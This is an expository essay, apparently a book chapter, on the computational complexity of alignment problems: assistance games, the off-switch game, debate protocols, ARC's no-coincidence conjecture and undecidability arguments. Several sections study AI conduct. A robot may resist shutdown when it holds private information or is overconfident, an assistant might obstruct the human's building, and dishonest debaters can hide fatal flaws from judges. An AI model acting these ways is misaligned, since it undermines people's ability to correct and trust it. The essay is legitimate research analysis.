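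A decentralized POMDP has several agents who share a reward but see different observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first published in 2000, prove that planning for two such agents is NEXP-complete. They start from a puzzle like Levin's, in which a huge grid must be tiled so that all neighbouring tiles fit. The environment gives each agent a random position in the grid, and each agent names a tile without knowing the other's position. The agents lose a point if the positions are the same and the tiles differ, if the positions are adjacent and the tiles don't fit, or if either agent puts the wrong tile in the top left corner. They can be sure of losing nothing only if both work from the same valid tiling. For a grid with about a million cells on each side, handing out the positions takes 80 steps,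 but the tiling contains about a trillion tiles.

| Model | What an agent can't see | Complexity | Conjecture needed for intractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | Nothing | P-complete | Not intractable |
| POMDP, limited steps | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Decentralized POMDP, limited steps | Part of the state, and what the others see | NEXP-complete | None |
| POMDP, unlimited steps | Part of the state | Undecidable | None |

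The intractability of planning for teams doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, because the hierarchy theorems imply that P ≠ NEXP. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump in complexity from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state. If all the agents' observations become public, the team can plan as a single agent again. Just allowing the agents to communicate isn't enough. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every problem class they studied, though some of those classes were already in P.

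### The human knows the reward and the robot does not

An assistant and its user form a team of this kind, because the user knows what she wants and the assistant doesn't. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot. The game starts with a state of the world and a reward function drawn at random, using probabilities known to both players. Only the human sees the reward function. At each step both players see the current state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. Both receive the human's reward, so she has a reason to teach the robot and it has a reason to learn.

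The best known methods for decentralized POMDPs take doubly exponential time in the worst case. But here the human's only private information is the reward function, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to turn the game into a POMDP for one imaginary planner, called the coordinator:

1. The coordinator sees only what both players see, namely the states and actions so far.
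2. At each step, it gives the robot an action. It gives the human a rule that lists one action for each reward function she might have.
3. The human looks up her own reward function and takes the action listed for it.
4. The coordinator sees her action and rules out every reward function for which the rule listed a different one.

The hidden state of this POMDP consists of the state of the world and the reward function. With 1,000 world states and ten reward functions, there are 10,000 hidden states. In a general decentralized problem, the coordinator would also need to track everything each agent might have seen in private, and the number of such histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. The reduction also shows that to play perfectly, the robot needs only the current state and its current belief about the reward, not the whole history.

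However, the coordinator has many more actions to choose from. If the human has ten possible actions and ten possible reward functions, the coordinator has to consider 10¹⁰ rules at each step, each combined with every possible robot action. Trying them all takes exponential time but not exponential memory, because a program can go through them one by one. For a limited number of steps, the game therefore drops from NEXP to PSPACE.

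*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) shows how to avoid searching through the rules. Because planning works backwards, the planner already has the robot's intended response to anything the human might do, so it can calculate her best action directly for each reward function. It then has to search only the robot's own actions. If the human has A actions and there are R possible reward functions, this divides the time and memory for each planning step by about A^R, and the resulting policy is still optimal.

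The test was a cooking game in which the human wants one of several recipes and both players add ingredients. With three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new method took 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the game with six in 0.31 seconds.

These savings don't make the general problem tractable. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Fern and colleagues proved in 2014 that choosing an assistant's best action is PSPACE-complete even if every action has a predictable effect. Their model treats the human as part of the environment, so the difficulty doesn't come from planning the human's actions as well.

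### Two objects, two preferences and three steps

Suppose a human and a robot make paperclips and staples, in a simplified version of an example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The human wants only one of the two, and the robot considers both equally likely. Each makes one item per step for three steps, and every item of the kind the human wants is worth one point.

A plan for the robot specifies seven choices: one for the first step, two for the second (one for each item she might have made), and four for the third. With two options each time, there are 2⁷ = 128 plans. The coordinator makes the same seven choices but has eight options each time, because it combines one of the robot's two actions with one of four rules for the human: make paperclips, make staples, make what she wants, or make what she doesn't want. This gives 8⁷ joint plans, or about 2.1 million. The update by Malik and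 colleagues reduces the search to the robot's 128.

The robot can hold only three beliefs: it is undecided, sure that she wants paperclips, or sure that she wants staples. In the best joint plan, she always makes what she wants, while the robot guesses once and then copies her. They average 5.5 points out of a possible 6. If the robot ignored her actions, the average would fall to 4.5.

Here is how the numbers grow if she still wants only one kind of item but there are more kinds and more steps:

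| | 2 kinds, 3 steps | 10 kinds, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Possible beliefs | 3 | 1,023 |
| Rules for the human at each step | 4 | 10¹⁰ |
| Choices in a robot plan | 7 | 1,111,111,111 |
| Robot plans | 128 | 10^1,111,111,111 |
| Joint plans | 2.1 million | 10^12,222,222,221 |

A planner doesn't have to list all these plans, because it needs only one best action for each belief at each step. With 1,023 beliefs, the larger game is still manageable. But each additional possible preference roughly doubles the number of beliefs. If she might want any combination of the ten kinds, there are 1,024 possible preferences and about 10³⁰⁸ possible beliefs. If she sometimes makes mistakes, there are even more beliefs, because her actions then shift the robot's probabilities without ruling anything out.

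Planning can be hard even in a single round. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a human who sends one of k signals to an assistant, which then picks an option. Suppose she has one of six equally likely preferences and can send one of two signals, so the assistant can use only two options, one per signal. The first option satisfies preferences 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second satisfies 1, 2 and 5, and the third satisfies 3, 4 and 6. The second and third options together satisfy all six preferences, but choosing the first because it satisfies the most leaves one unsatisfied whatever the other choice is.

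With many options and signals, this is maximum coverage, a known NP-hard problem. Even guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible result is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms for the two players that approach this 63% over many rounds. They leave open how to extend these algorithms to long tasks with a fixed preference, the case an assistant usually faces.

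### Helping someone build a house

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) gave up exact planning and trained an assistant for a game based on Minecraft. A human builds a house in a grid of 1,100 cells, and only the human can see the plan of the finished house. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the grid and lose one for each incorrect change.

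They first fixed a model of how the human behaves, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly learned to do nothing. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, and much of the reward depended on the human's actions.

AssistanceZero therefore separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. One neural network produces four outputs: promising actions, the expected future reward, the human's likely next action, and a probability for each type of block in each cell. With ten block types, the last output takes 11,000 numbers instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. During training, a tree search uses the predictions to simulate what might follow from each action, and the network learns from the results. With the same simulated human, the assistant trained with AssistanceZero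 built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared it with assistants trained by imitation. One predicts what the human will do next, much as code-completion tools do. Another starts from that model and learns to copy an expert human assistant. This table gives the results with a more realistic simulated human:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
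|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses with and without help. They rated AssistanceZero's assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for an actual expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero's assistant than alone. The assistant learned from corrections, often removing the other misplaced blocks after someone broke one or two.

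The experiment shows that a PSPACE-hard class can contain large, useful instances that are manageable in practice. Houses have a lot of structure, and jobs such as digging out the foundations require little knowledge of the plan. It's less clear how far this extends to human values, where nobody can count the correct blocks at the end. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their assistant with one trained by full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used for chatbots, because it doesn't easily fit a two-player game.

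### What approximation does to the guarantees

An exact solution of the game is the best possible pair of policies. AssistanceZero has no proven bound on how far it falls short of that. Malik and colleagues prove a bound for a simpler method that plans only for a sample of beliefs, but the bound is loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9 per step and every reachable belief is within 0.01 of a sampled one, the bound allows an error as large as 1, when the highest possible total reward is 10. Guaranteeing a small error requires a dense sample, whose size grows exponentially with the number of preferences.

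The exact solution also assumes that the human follows the joint policy, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that nobody can program a real person to do so. In the cooking game, the best joint policy has her do nothing at first if she wants a sandwich, because adding bread might suggest that she wants soup. Malik and colleagues found that the pair made the right recipe more than 90% of the time when she signalled like this, but only about 70% of the time when she cooked efficiently, as if alone.

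Shortcuts in training can change the assistant's incentives too. To help PPO learn, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

The best-known safety argument for an agent that is unsure what people want comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average if the human always stops the robot when the action is harmful and lets it act otherwise.

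If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so it is still the better choice if e is below 0.4. More generally, when the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot inclined to act should wait if the probability that the human is wrong is lower than the probability that the action is harmful.

That comparison uses the robot's own estimate of the risk, which approximate inference can get badly wrong. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is good, it will wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time. This is a realistic worry because AVRIL, one of the fast methods in the previous section, was badly overconfident. Approximate planning can also introduce errors when the robot compares its options. For a robot that is 99% sure, waiting for a human who never errs is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 9.8, so an error of just over 0.1 could lead it to act without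 waiting for her. I think the argument holds under approximation only when the robot remains unsure enough that waiting is much better than acting.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give an example in which a common simplification prevents a human from correcting a robot. The human and the robot each have one block left to place. The shape she wants needs both blocks at the side, while the alternative needs one at the side and one on top. Under the simplification, the robot assumes she acts as if she were alone, so it expects her to place her block at the side every time if she wants the first shape and half the time if she wants the second. If the robot initially gives the first shape a 20% probability, seeing her place her block at the side raises this only to 33%. It then places its own block on top, which completes the wrong shape. If she places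 her block on top instead, the robot places its block at the side and completes the same wrong shape.

A robot that expects her to signal takes a block at the side to mean the first shape and a block on top to mean the second, so she can get either. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that whenever the person can signal every goal in one step without penalty, as she can here, a fast algorithm finds an exact solution. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. For other games, they consider planning over beliefs still too slow to use while the robot is assisting someone.

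Even a robot that computes an exact solution may resist being switched off. *The Oversight Game* cites a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues that this can happen when the robot has private information, even if it shares the human's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore gives the robot the goal of keeping its off switch working, and proves that a small set of such goals guarantees corrigibility in a version of the game with private information.

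## Asking for a checkable argument instead of an answer

NP-hardness describes how hard it is to find an answer without help, but checking an answer that someone else supplies can take far less computation. A satisfying setting for a 3-SAT formula may take billions of years to find, but anyone who receives it can confirm it in a moment. Theorists call such a short, checkable proof a certificate. Someone who can't work out whether a system is safe could therefore ask its developer, or the system itself, for an argument to check.

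"No input makes this network misbehave" is a coNP claim, and we know of no general way to give short certificates for such claims. But a checker who can question the prover can confirm far more than one who only reads a finished proof.

### Questioning a helper

In an interactive proof, a powerful helper tries to convince a polynomial-time checker that a claim is true, and the checker asks questions that depend on random numbers. The checker should almost always accept a true claim from an honest helper and almost never accept a false one, whatever the helper says.

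Suppose a helper claims that the three-clause formula from earlier sections has exactly five satisfying settings. The helper and the person checking the claim first turn the formula into a polynomial. For example, the clause (x or y or z) becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z), which is 0 when all three variables are 0, and 1 at every other setting. Multiplying the polynomials for the three clauses gives P(x, y, z), which is 1 at the settings that satisfy the formula and 0 at the others. The helper is now claiming that the values of P at the eight settings add up to 5.

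1. The helper leaves x open, adds up P over the four settings of y and z, and sends the result, 2 + x.
2. The checker confirms that the values of 2 + x at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 3, add up to 5.
3. The checker picks a random number for x, say 10, and asks the helper to show that the sum over y and z is 12 when x is 10.
4. They do the same for y and then z. No sum is left at that point, so the checker computes P at the three chosen numbers and compares.

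A helper who claimed six settings would have to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, such as 2 + 2x. This agrees with the correct polynomial only at x = 0. At x = 10 it gives the wrong value, 22, so the helper has to defend another false claim in the next round, and the checker detects the lie at the end with its own calculation. With 300 variables and 1,000 clauses, and arithmetic modulo a prime larger than 2³⁰⁰, the checker accepts a false claim with probability below 10⁻⁸⁴.

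A helper can show that a formula is unsatisfiable by using the same method with a claimed total of 0. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan discovered the method, and Adi Shamir extended it in 1990 to every problem in PSPACE. Interactive proofs can't go beyond PSPACE, because a program can compute the best helper's chance of success with a polynomial amount of memory, much as it can for a two-player game. Theorists write this equivalence as IP = PSPACE.

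The checker does little computation, but an honest helper may have to add up 2³⁰⁰ values. The method also requires writing the question as a polynomial, which nobody knows how to do for a question such as "would a careful person approve of this plan?"

### Two debaters and a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a human decides who won. They argued, by analogy with complexity theory, that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE.

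The game between Verifier and Falsifier in the first section is a debate of this kind. A judge only has to check whether the players' final setting satisfies the formula. The judge sees one line of play out of a huge number, but if neither player makes a mistake, the winner of that line is the one who can force a win. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, note that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n for a question of length n, which is about 20 times some constant for a million-bit question.

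Debate doesn't require polynomials, so a person can be the judge, but the debaters must be perfect. Lechner and colleagues doubt that AI systems will ever solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, appears to do so, they think it has probably learned something about the instances that nature produces. They add that training may never find a winning strategy even when one exists. In some cases in their model of learning from debates, opposing debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters can learn them with only a constant number of mistakes. A judge's errors can also multiply the learner's mistakes. In some cases, a learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong rulings force it to make a number proportional to d × k.

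In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras reduced the computation that an honest debater needs. In their doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes out a computation step by step, including the points where it relies on human judgement. The other looks for a wrong step and stops the debate there, and the judge examines only that step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains that both debaters then need only polynomial time.

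The drawback is that someone has to write out the whole argument. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection. In a recursive debate, by contrast, the first debater splits a claim into a few subclaims, the second picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the judge can settle the disputed subclaim, so they never have to write out the rest of the argument.

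### A flaw that neither side can find

Experiments with human debaters and judges revealed a weakness in recursive debate. *Debate update* (Barnes, 2020) reports that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find.

Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime. She splits this into four subclaims: 91 has no factor among 2–3, none among 4–5, none among 6–7, and none among 8–9. (If 91 weren't prime, it would have a factor below its square root, about 9.5.) Bob can easily see that the third subclaim is false, since 91 is 7 × 13. But if the number is the product of two random 300-digit primes, each of the four ranges contains far too many candidates to check. Bob can run a fast test that proves the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. Both debaters then know that one of Alice's subclaims is false, but neither can tell which. If Bob guesses,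 he will almost certainly pick a true one at some stage and lose.

The judge can't take Bob's failure to find a flaw as evidence of anything, because Bob would also fail if Alice made the same argument about a number that really is prime, where there is no flaw to find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Bob express uncertainty by giving a probability for each subclaim instead of choosing. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and that subclaim is the next to be split. She gains points if she is right about the direction and loses points if she is wrong. Part of the score depends on whether Bob's probability for a claim is consistent with those he gives for its parts. In the last round, the judge rules on the remaining claim directly.

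In the example, Bob can give each of the four subclaims a probability of 75%. If Alice picks one at random, says that 75% is too low and gets a ruling on that subclaim, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the rest of the time, for an average of zero. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, as long as he knows as much as Alice does about where it is.

### Arguments that survive small errors

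This scoring creates a problem for an honest Alice. Suppose she presents a correct proof of 1,000 steps, and Bob gives each step a 99.9% probability of being correct. If errors in different steps are independent, the whole proof has only about a 37% chance of being correct, so Bob can call the conclusion doubtful without contradicting himself. Alice gains almost nothing by disputing any one step, because Bob's probability for it is off by only 0.1 percentage points.

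Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. For the 1,000-step proof, ρ is 1,000. A conclusion might instead rest on a majority of 99 published studies. If 66 support it, reversing it requires overturning 17 of them, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 support it, overturning any one of them is enough, and ρ is 50.

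The paper proves that an honest Alice with a stable argument, who can answer every subclaim that comes up, is guaranteed a certain average score against any Bob, and that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average score lower without using vastly more computation than she does. The second guarantee holds even if the dishonest Alice's argument is unstable. An honest Alice whose only argument is unstable will lose, so instability makes the method less useful without making it less safe. An early version had an error in its main theorem, which defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects it.

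The guarantee about Bob has two weaknesses. His computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the correct answers, which only exponential computation could supply, and whether ordinary training would find him is an open question.

Beth Barnes, who wrote the 2020 report, admired the theorem but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of the problem. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the work, she pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that fails if any step is wrong. Her original question was how to tell honest arguments of this sort from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't answer it. Irving agreed with much of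 this and wanted more experiments. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring a proof in Lean that a computer can check, and keeping debate for claims supported by many separate pieces of evidence.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of questions. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, which makes her lose, or picks one of her subclaims at random with suitable probabilities. If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support a conclusion and most of the 99 don't, then at least 17 of the 66 don't support it. Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by picking one of the 66 at random. If the argument has three such levels, he catches her in at least one of every 64 debates on average. About 300 debates give him a 99% chance of catching her at least once,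 whereas checking every branch would take 970,299 rulings.

| Debate protocol | What the honest side needs | Questions it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2018) | Perfect play | All of PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient (2023) | Polynomial time | Those with an argument that debaters can write out in full |
| Prover-estimator (2025) | Somewhat more computation than the opponent | Those with a stable argument; guarantee holds on average |
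| Li and colleagues (2026) | Roughly ρ^d debates for d levels | Those with a stable argument; guarantee holds for every question |

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only returns rulings. This lower bound is on the number of rulings rather than computing time, so it doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. Researchers therefore know in advance that to make debate work for more questions, they will have to assume something about how people judge.

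### Whether surprising behaviour has a short explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, wants a different kind of checkable argument, one that explains why a neural network behaves as it does. In two posts from December 2022, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* and *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano looked for reasons why this might be intractable. The second question matters because a model can produce the same reassuring output for a good reason or a bad one. Similarly, the number 7 passes the basic Fermat test for primes because it is prime, but 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for a different reason. Better tests can tell these cases apart, but some mechanisms inside a neural network may be impossible to distinguish efficiently.

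The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later turned part of its optimism into a mathematical conjecture that could prove false. Eric Neyman set it out in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The name comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason.

The conjecture concerns reversible Boolean circuits, whose gates never merge two different inputs into the same output. Such a circuit C turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

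- for every C with property P, some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

A circuit that behaved randomly would be extremely unlikely to have property P. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance that none of them do is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. If a circuit flips every bit, for example, an input ending in ten zeros gives an output ending in ten ones. The advice π is meant to point out a reason of this kind.

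Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard. Given a formula, one can build a circuit that splits its input into three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. The circuit changes nothing if x satisfies the formula and flips every bit of z otherwise. If z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when x satisfies the formula, so the circuit has property P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt.

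The conjecture avoids this by letting V wrongly accept some circuits, including ones built from formulas, as long as it rejects 99% of random ones. Some wrong acceptances are probably unavoidable. A circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any pattern has about a 37% chance of having property P. V must accept every such circuit that has P, but it may be unable to distinguish them from the others. V would therefore check whether the property is plausible given the circuit's structure, without proving that it holds.

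The conjecture only concerns whether good explanations exist, so even if it is true, finding the advice may be intractable, just as finding a satisfying setting can be. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, think that the conjecture's failure would be evidence that inscrutable circuits are common and probably occur inside AI models. They show that very wide networks of certain kinds behave much like random functions, and then propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks with random weights.

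The conjecture still appears to be open as of December 2026. ARC suspects that if it is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. But someone could still refute it, or find a verifier that seems to work.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has itself moved on to the goal described in a 2025 post, *Competing with sampling*. It wants to predict a network's average behaviour from its weights, at least as efficiently as by running the network on random inputs. Random tests tend to miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in a trillion uses, but an analysis of the weights might reveal how likely it is. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that the group can now beat random sampling on simple networks with random weights. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack,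 and ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem involving that structure. It has largely set aside its plan to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reason. ARC hopes to record structure as it forms during training, because someone could obfuscate a finished network.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that explaining a network is not much harder than training it. He thinks the first is very likely true but gives the second less than a 50% chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if the approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. Without a hardness proof, it is sensible to work first, as ARC does, on the step most likely to be intractable.

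### Certificates for single cases

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour, even with unlimited computing power, and therefore recommends certificates. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a string of a million random bits almost always has a complexity close to a million. Here x records one decision by an AI system: its input, its output and the policy it must follow.

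Hasan's theorem applies to any sound formal system whose proofs a computer can list. Once n is large enough, the system can't prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and K(x) is greater than n", where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. If it could, a program could search the proofs until it found one of such a statement, and then print x. If the search instructions took 10,000 bits and n were a million, the program would need only about 20 more bits to specify n. A program of about 10,020 bits would then print x, contradicting the proven statement that any program that prints x is longer than a million bits.

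This is essentially a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, with a clause about compliance added. It shows that the system can't prove that x is complex. Hasan's conclusion that the system can't certify every complex x that complies doesn't follow from this. Suppose the policy is a speed limit of 50, and x contains a million random bits of sensor data followed by the chosen speed, 40. A program can instantly confirm that x complies, although nobody can prove how complex it is.

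As a remedy, Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each decision, so that the verifier only has to check the proof. If the conclusion about compliance were correct, this wouldn't help, because a decision that the formal system can't certify has no proof in that system to attach. The better reason for using such certificates is that they move the work of finding a proof from the checker to whoever proposes the action, who often knows why it is safe. A self-driving car's planner could attach the distances it calculated between its route and every nearby vehicle, and a small program could check that none is too short. The certificate would cover only the vehicles in the sensor data, so it wouldn't protect against one that the sensors had missed.

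## Conditional hardness compared with other grounds for giving up on a question

Hasan's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, however much computing time is available. Other writers on alignment have looked for limits that don't depend on running times or on conjectures such as P ≠ NP. They appeal to undecidability, the incompleteness of mathematics, or the amount of information that people and machines would have to exchange. If one of these arguments worked, it would be a firmer reason to give up on a question than conditional hardness.

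Four tests help to compare these grounds for giving up on a question. Does the result apply to real systems, which are finite? Does it depend on an unproved assumption? Does it show how much help would make the question answerable? Does it identify a similar question that someone could solve?

### Undecidability and arbitrary programs

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will harm people. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about alignment. Melo and colleagues assume that a judge function exists, which returns true or false for any input and output. A verifier would take any model's code and determine whether the judge approves of the model's output on every input.

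Such a verifier would fail in the same way as the halting checker in the first section. A model could run the verifier on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verifier predicts. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is Rice's theorem restated for AI.

The theorem assumes unlimited memory, but real computers have a finite amount. Melo and colleagues reply that checking one computer takes a much larger one, checking that one takes a larger one still, and so on for ever. They are right that checking takes much more time, but it doesn't take much more memory. Simulating a machine with M bits of memory takes about M bits, and a counter that can reach 2^M takes another M. A machine with slightly more than twice the memory could therefore determine whether the first one ever stops on a given input by simulating it for up to 2^M steps. For 80 bits, this would take the example machine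 from the first section two weeks, and each further bit would double the time.

On finite machines, the undecidable question becomes decidable, but it may take too long to answer. Deciding whether a program ever produces a forbidden output is PSPACE-complete if its memory counts towards the size of the instance. Calling this problem intractable requires assuming that P ≠ PSPACE, so the claim of undecidability has become a claim of conditional hardness.

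The theorem also covers arbitrary programs, but developers can choose which programs to write. Melo and colleagues stress this and recommend building systems from parts with proven properties. Their simplest design is a filter. Suppose an agent that buys office supplies may spend at most £1,000 per order. A small program checks each order and blocks any above the limit, and a timer ensures that no order is placed if the agent takes too long. The system then stays within the limit on every input, and nobody has to verify the model inside it.

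Linux already does something similar. Users can load small programs into the core of the operating system only if a built-in verifier can confirm that they will finish and stay within their permitted memory. The verifier rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then rewrite until they pass.

A filter depends on its judge function, which Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty. It is easy to write a function that checks a spending limit, but not one that recognizes manipulation. They also suggest giving a system a penalty that grows exponentially with time, so that stopping eventually becomes its best option. They present this as a guarantee that the system will halt, but it works only if the system maximizes the utility function its designers wrote, and by their own argument nobody can verify that for an arbitrary model. A plain step counter avoids this problem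 because it stops the system regardless of what the system maximizes.

### Every finite machine and every future version

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that restricting AI to finite machines that always halt doesn't solve the problem. According to the paper, exhaustive search can determine whether a system is safe in one fixed, finite environment, although this is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. Whether the system is safe in every finite environment is undecidable.

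The second claim uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof resembles Cook's, in which a formula describes a grid that records a machine's run. Cook's grid has a fixed number of rows, so a computer can try every way of filling it in. Trakhtenbrot's sentence allows a grid of any finite size, so a grid that satisfies the sentence exists exactly when the machine halts.

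But developers don't need a guarantee for every finite size, and any upper limit on memory, however large, makes the question decidable again. That leaves the PSPACE-hard case, for which Gumbau Mezquita explicitly assumes that P ≠ PSPACE. He concludes that some cases have no subexponential procedure, but the assumption rules out only polynomial-time ones. He illustrates this with chess on an ordinary board, which is a single finite game. Hardness theorems about n-by-n boards don't show that the 8-by-8 game is hard.

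Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite themselves, with a fixed procedure turning each version of a program into the next. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will be safe if and only if the current one is. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can be certified to stay safe.

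That conclusion doesn't follow. The theorem applies only if the procedure turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. If safety means respecting the £1,000 limit, an update procedure that puts every new version behind the same filter never does this, because every later version respects the limit however much the program inside changes. Even when the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every starting program. Someone may still be able to prove that a particular system stays safe.

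He also argues that one AI system can't solve the problem by supervising another, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would have to be just as general and so as hard to verify. Interactive proofs are a counterexample in the finite case. A polynomial-time checker can confirm any claim in PSPACE by questioning a far more powerful helper it has no reason to trust, though the helper may need an enormous amount of computation.

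Theorems of this kind are still being published, for example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026). They are useful to anyone planning a tool that must handle every program, because no future algorithm can overturn them. But a developer needs only one program that is safe, useful and possible to certify.

### How much people and machines would have to tell each other

A question can also be out of reach because the necessary information is in someone else's head. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, measures this by counting the bits that people and AI systems must exchange before they agree. The model builds on Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two rational people with the same prior can't knowingly go on disagreeing. Nayebi drops the assumption of a shared prior:

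- There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M tasks.
- Each task has D possible states, and an objective that gives every state a score between 0 and 1.
- Each agent starts with its own prior and knows only part of what there is to know about the current state.
- The agents exchange messages until, on every task, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

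Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, every protocol needs a number of bits at least proportional to M × N² × log(1/ε).

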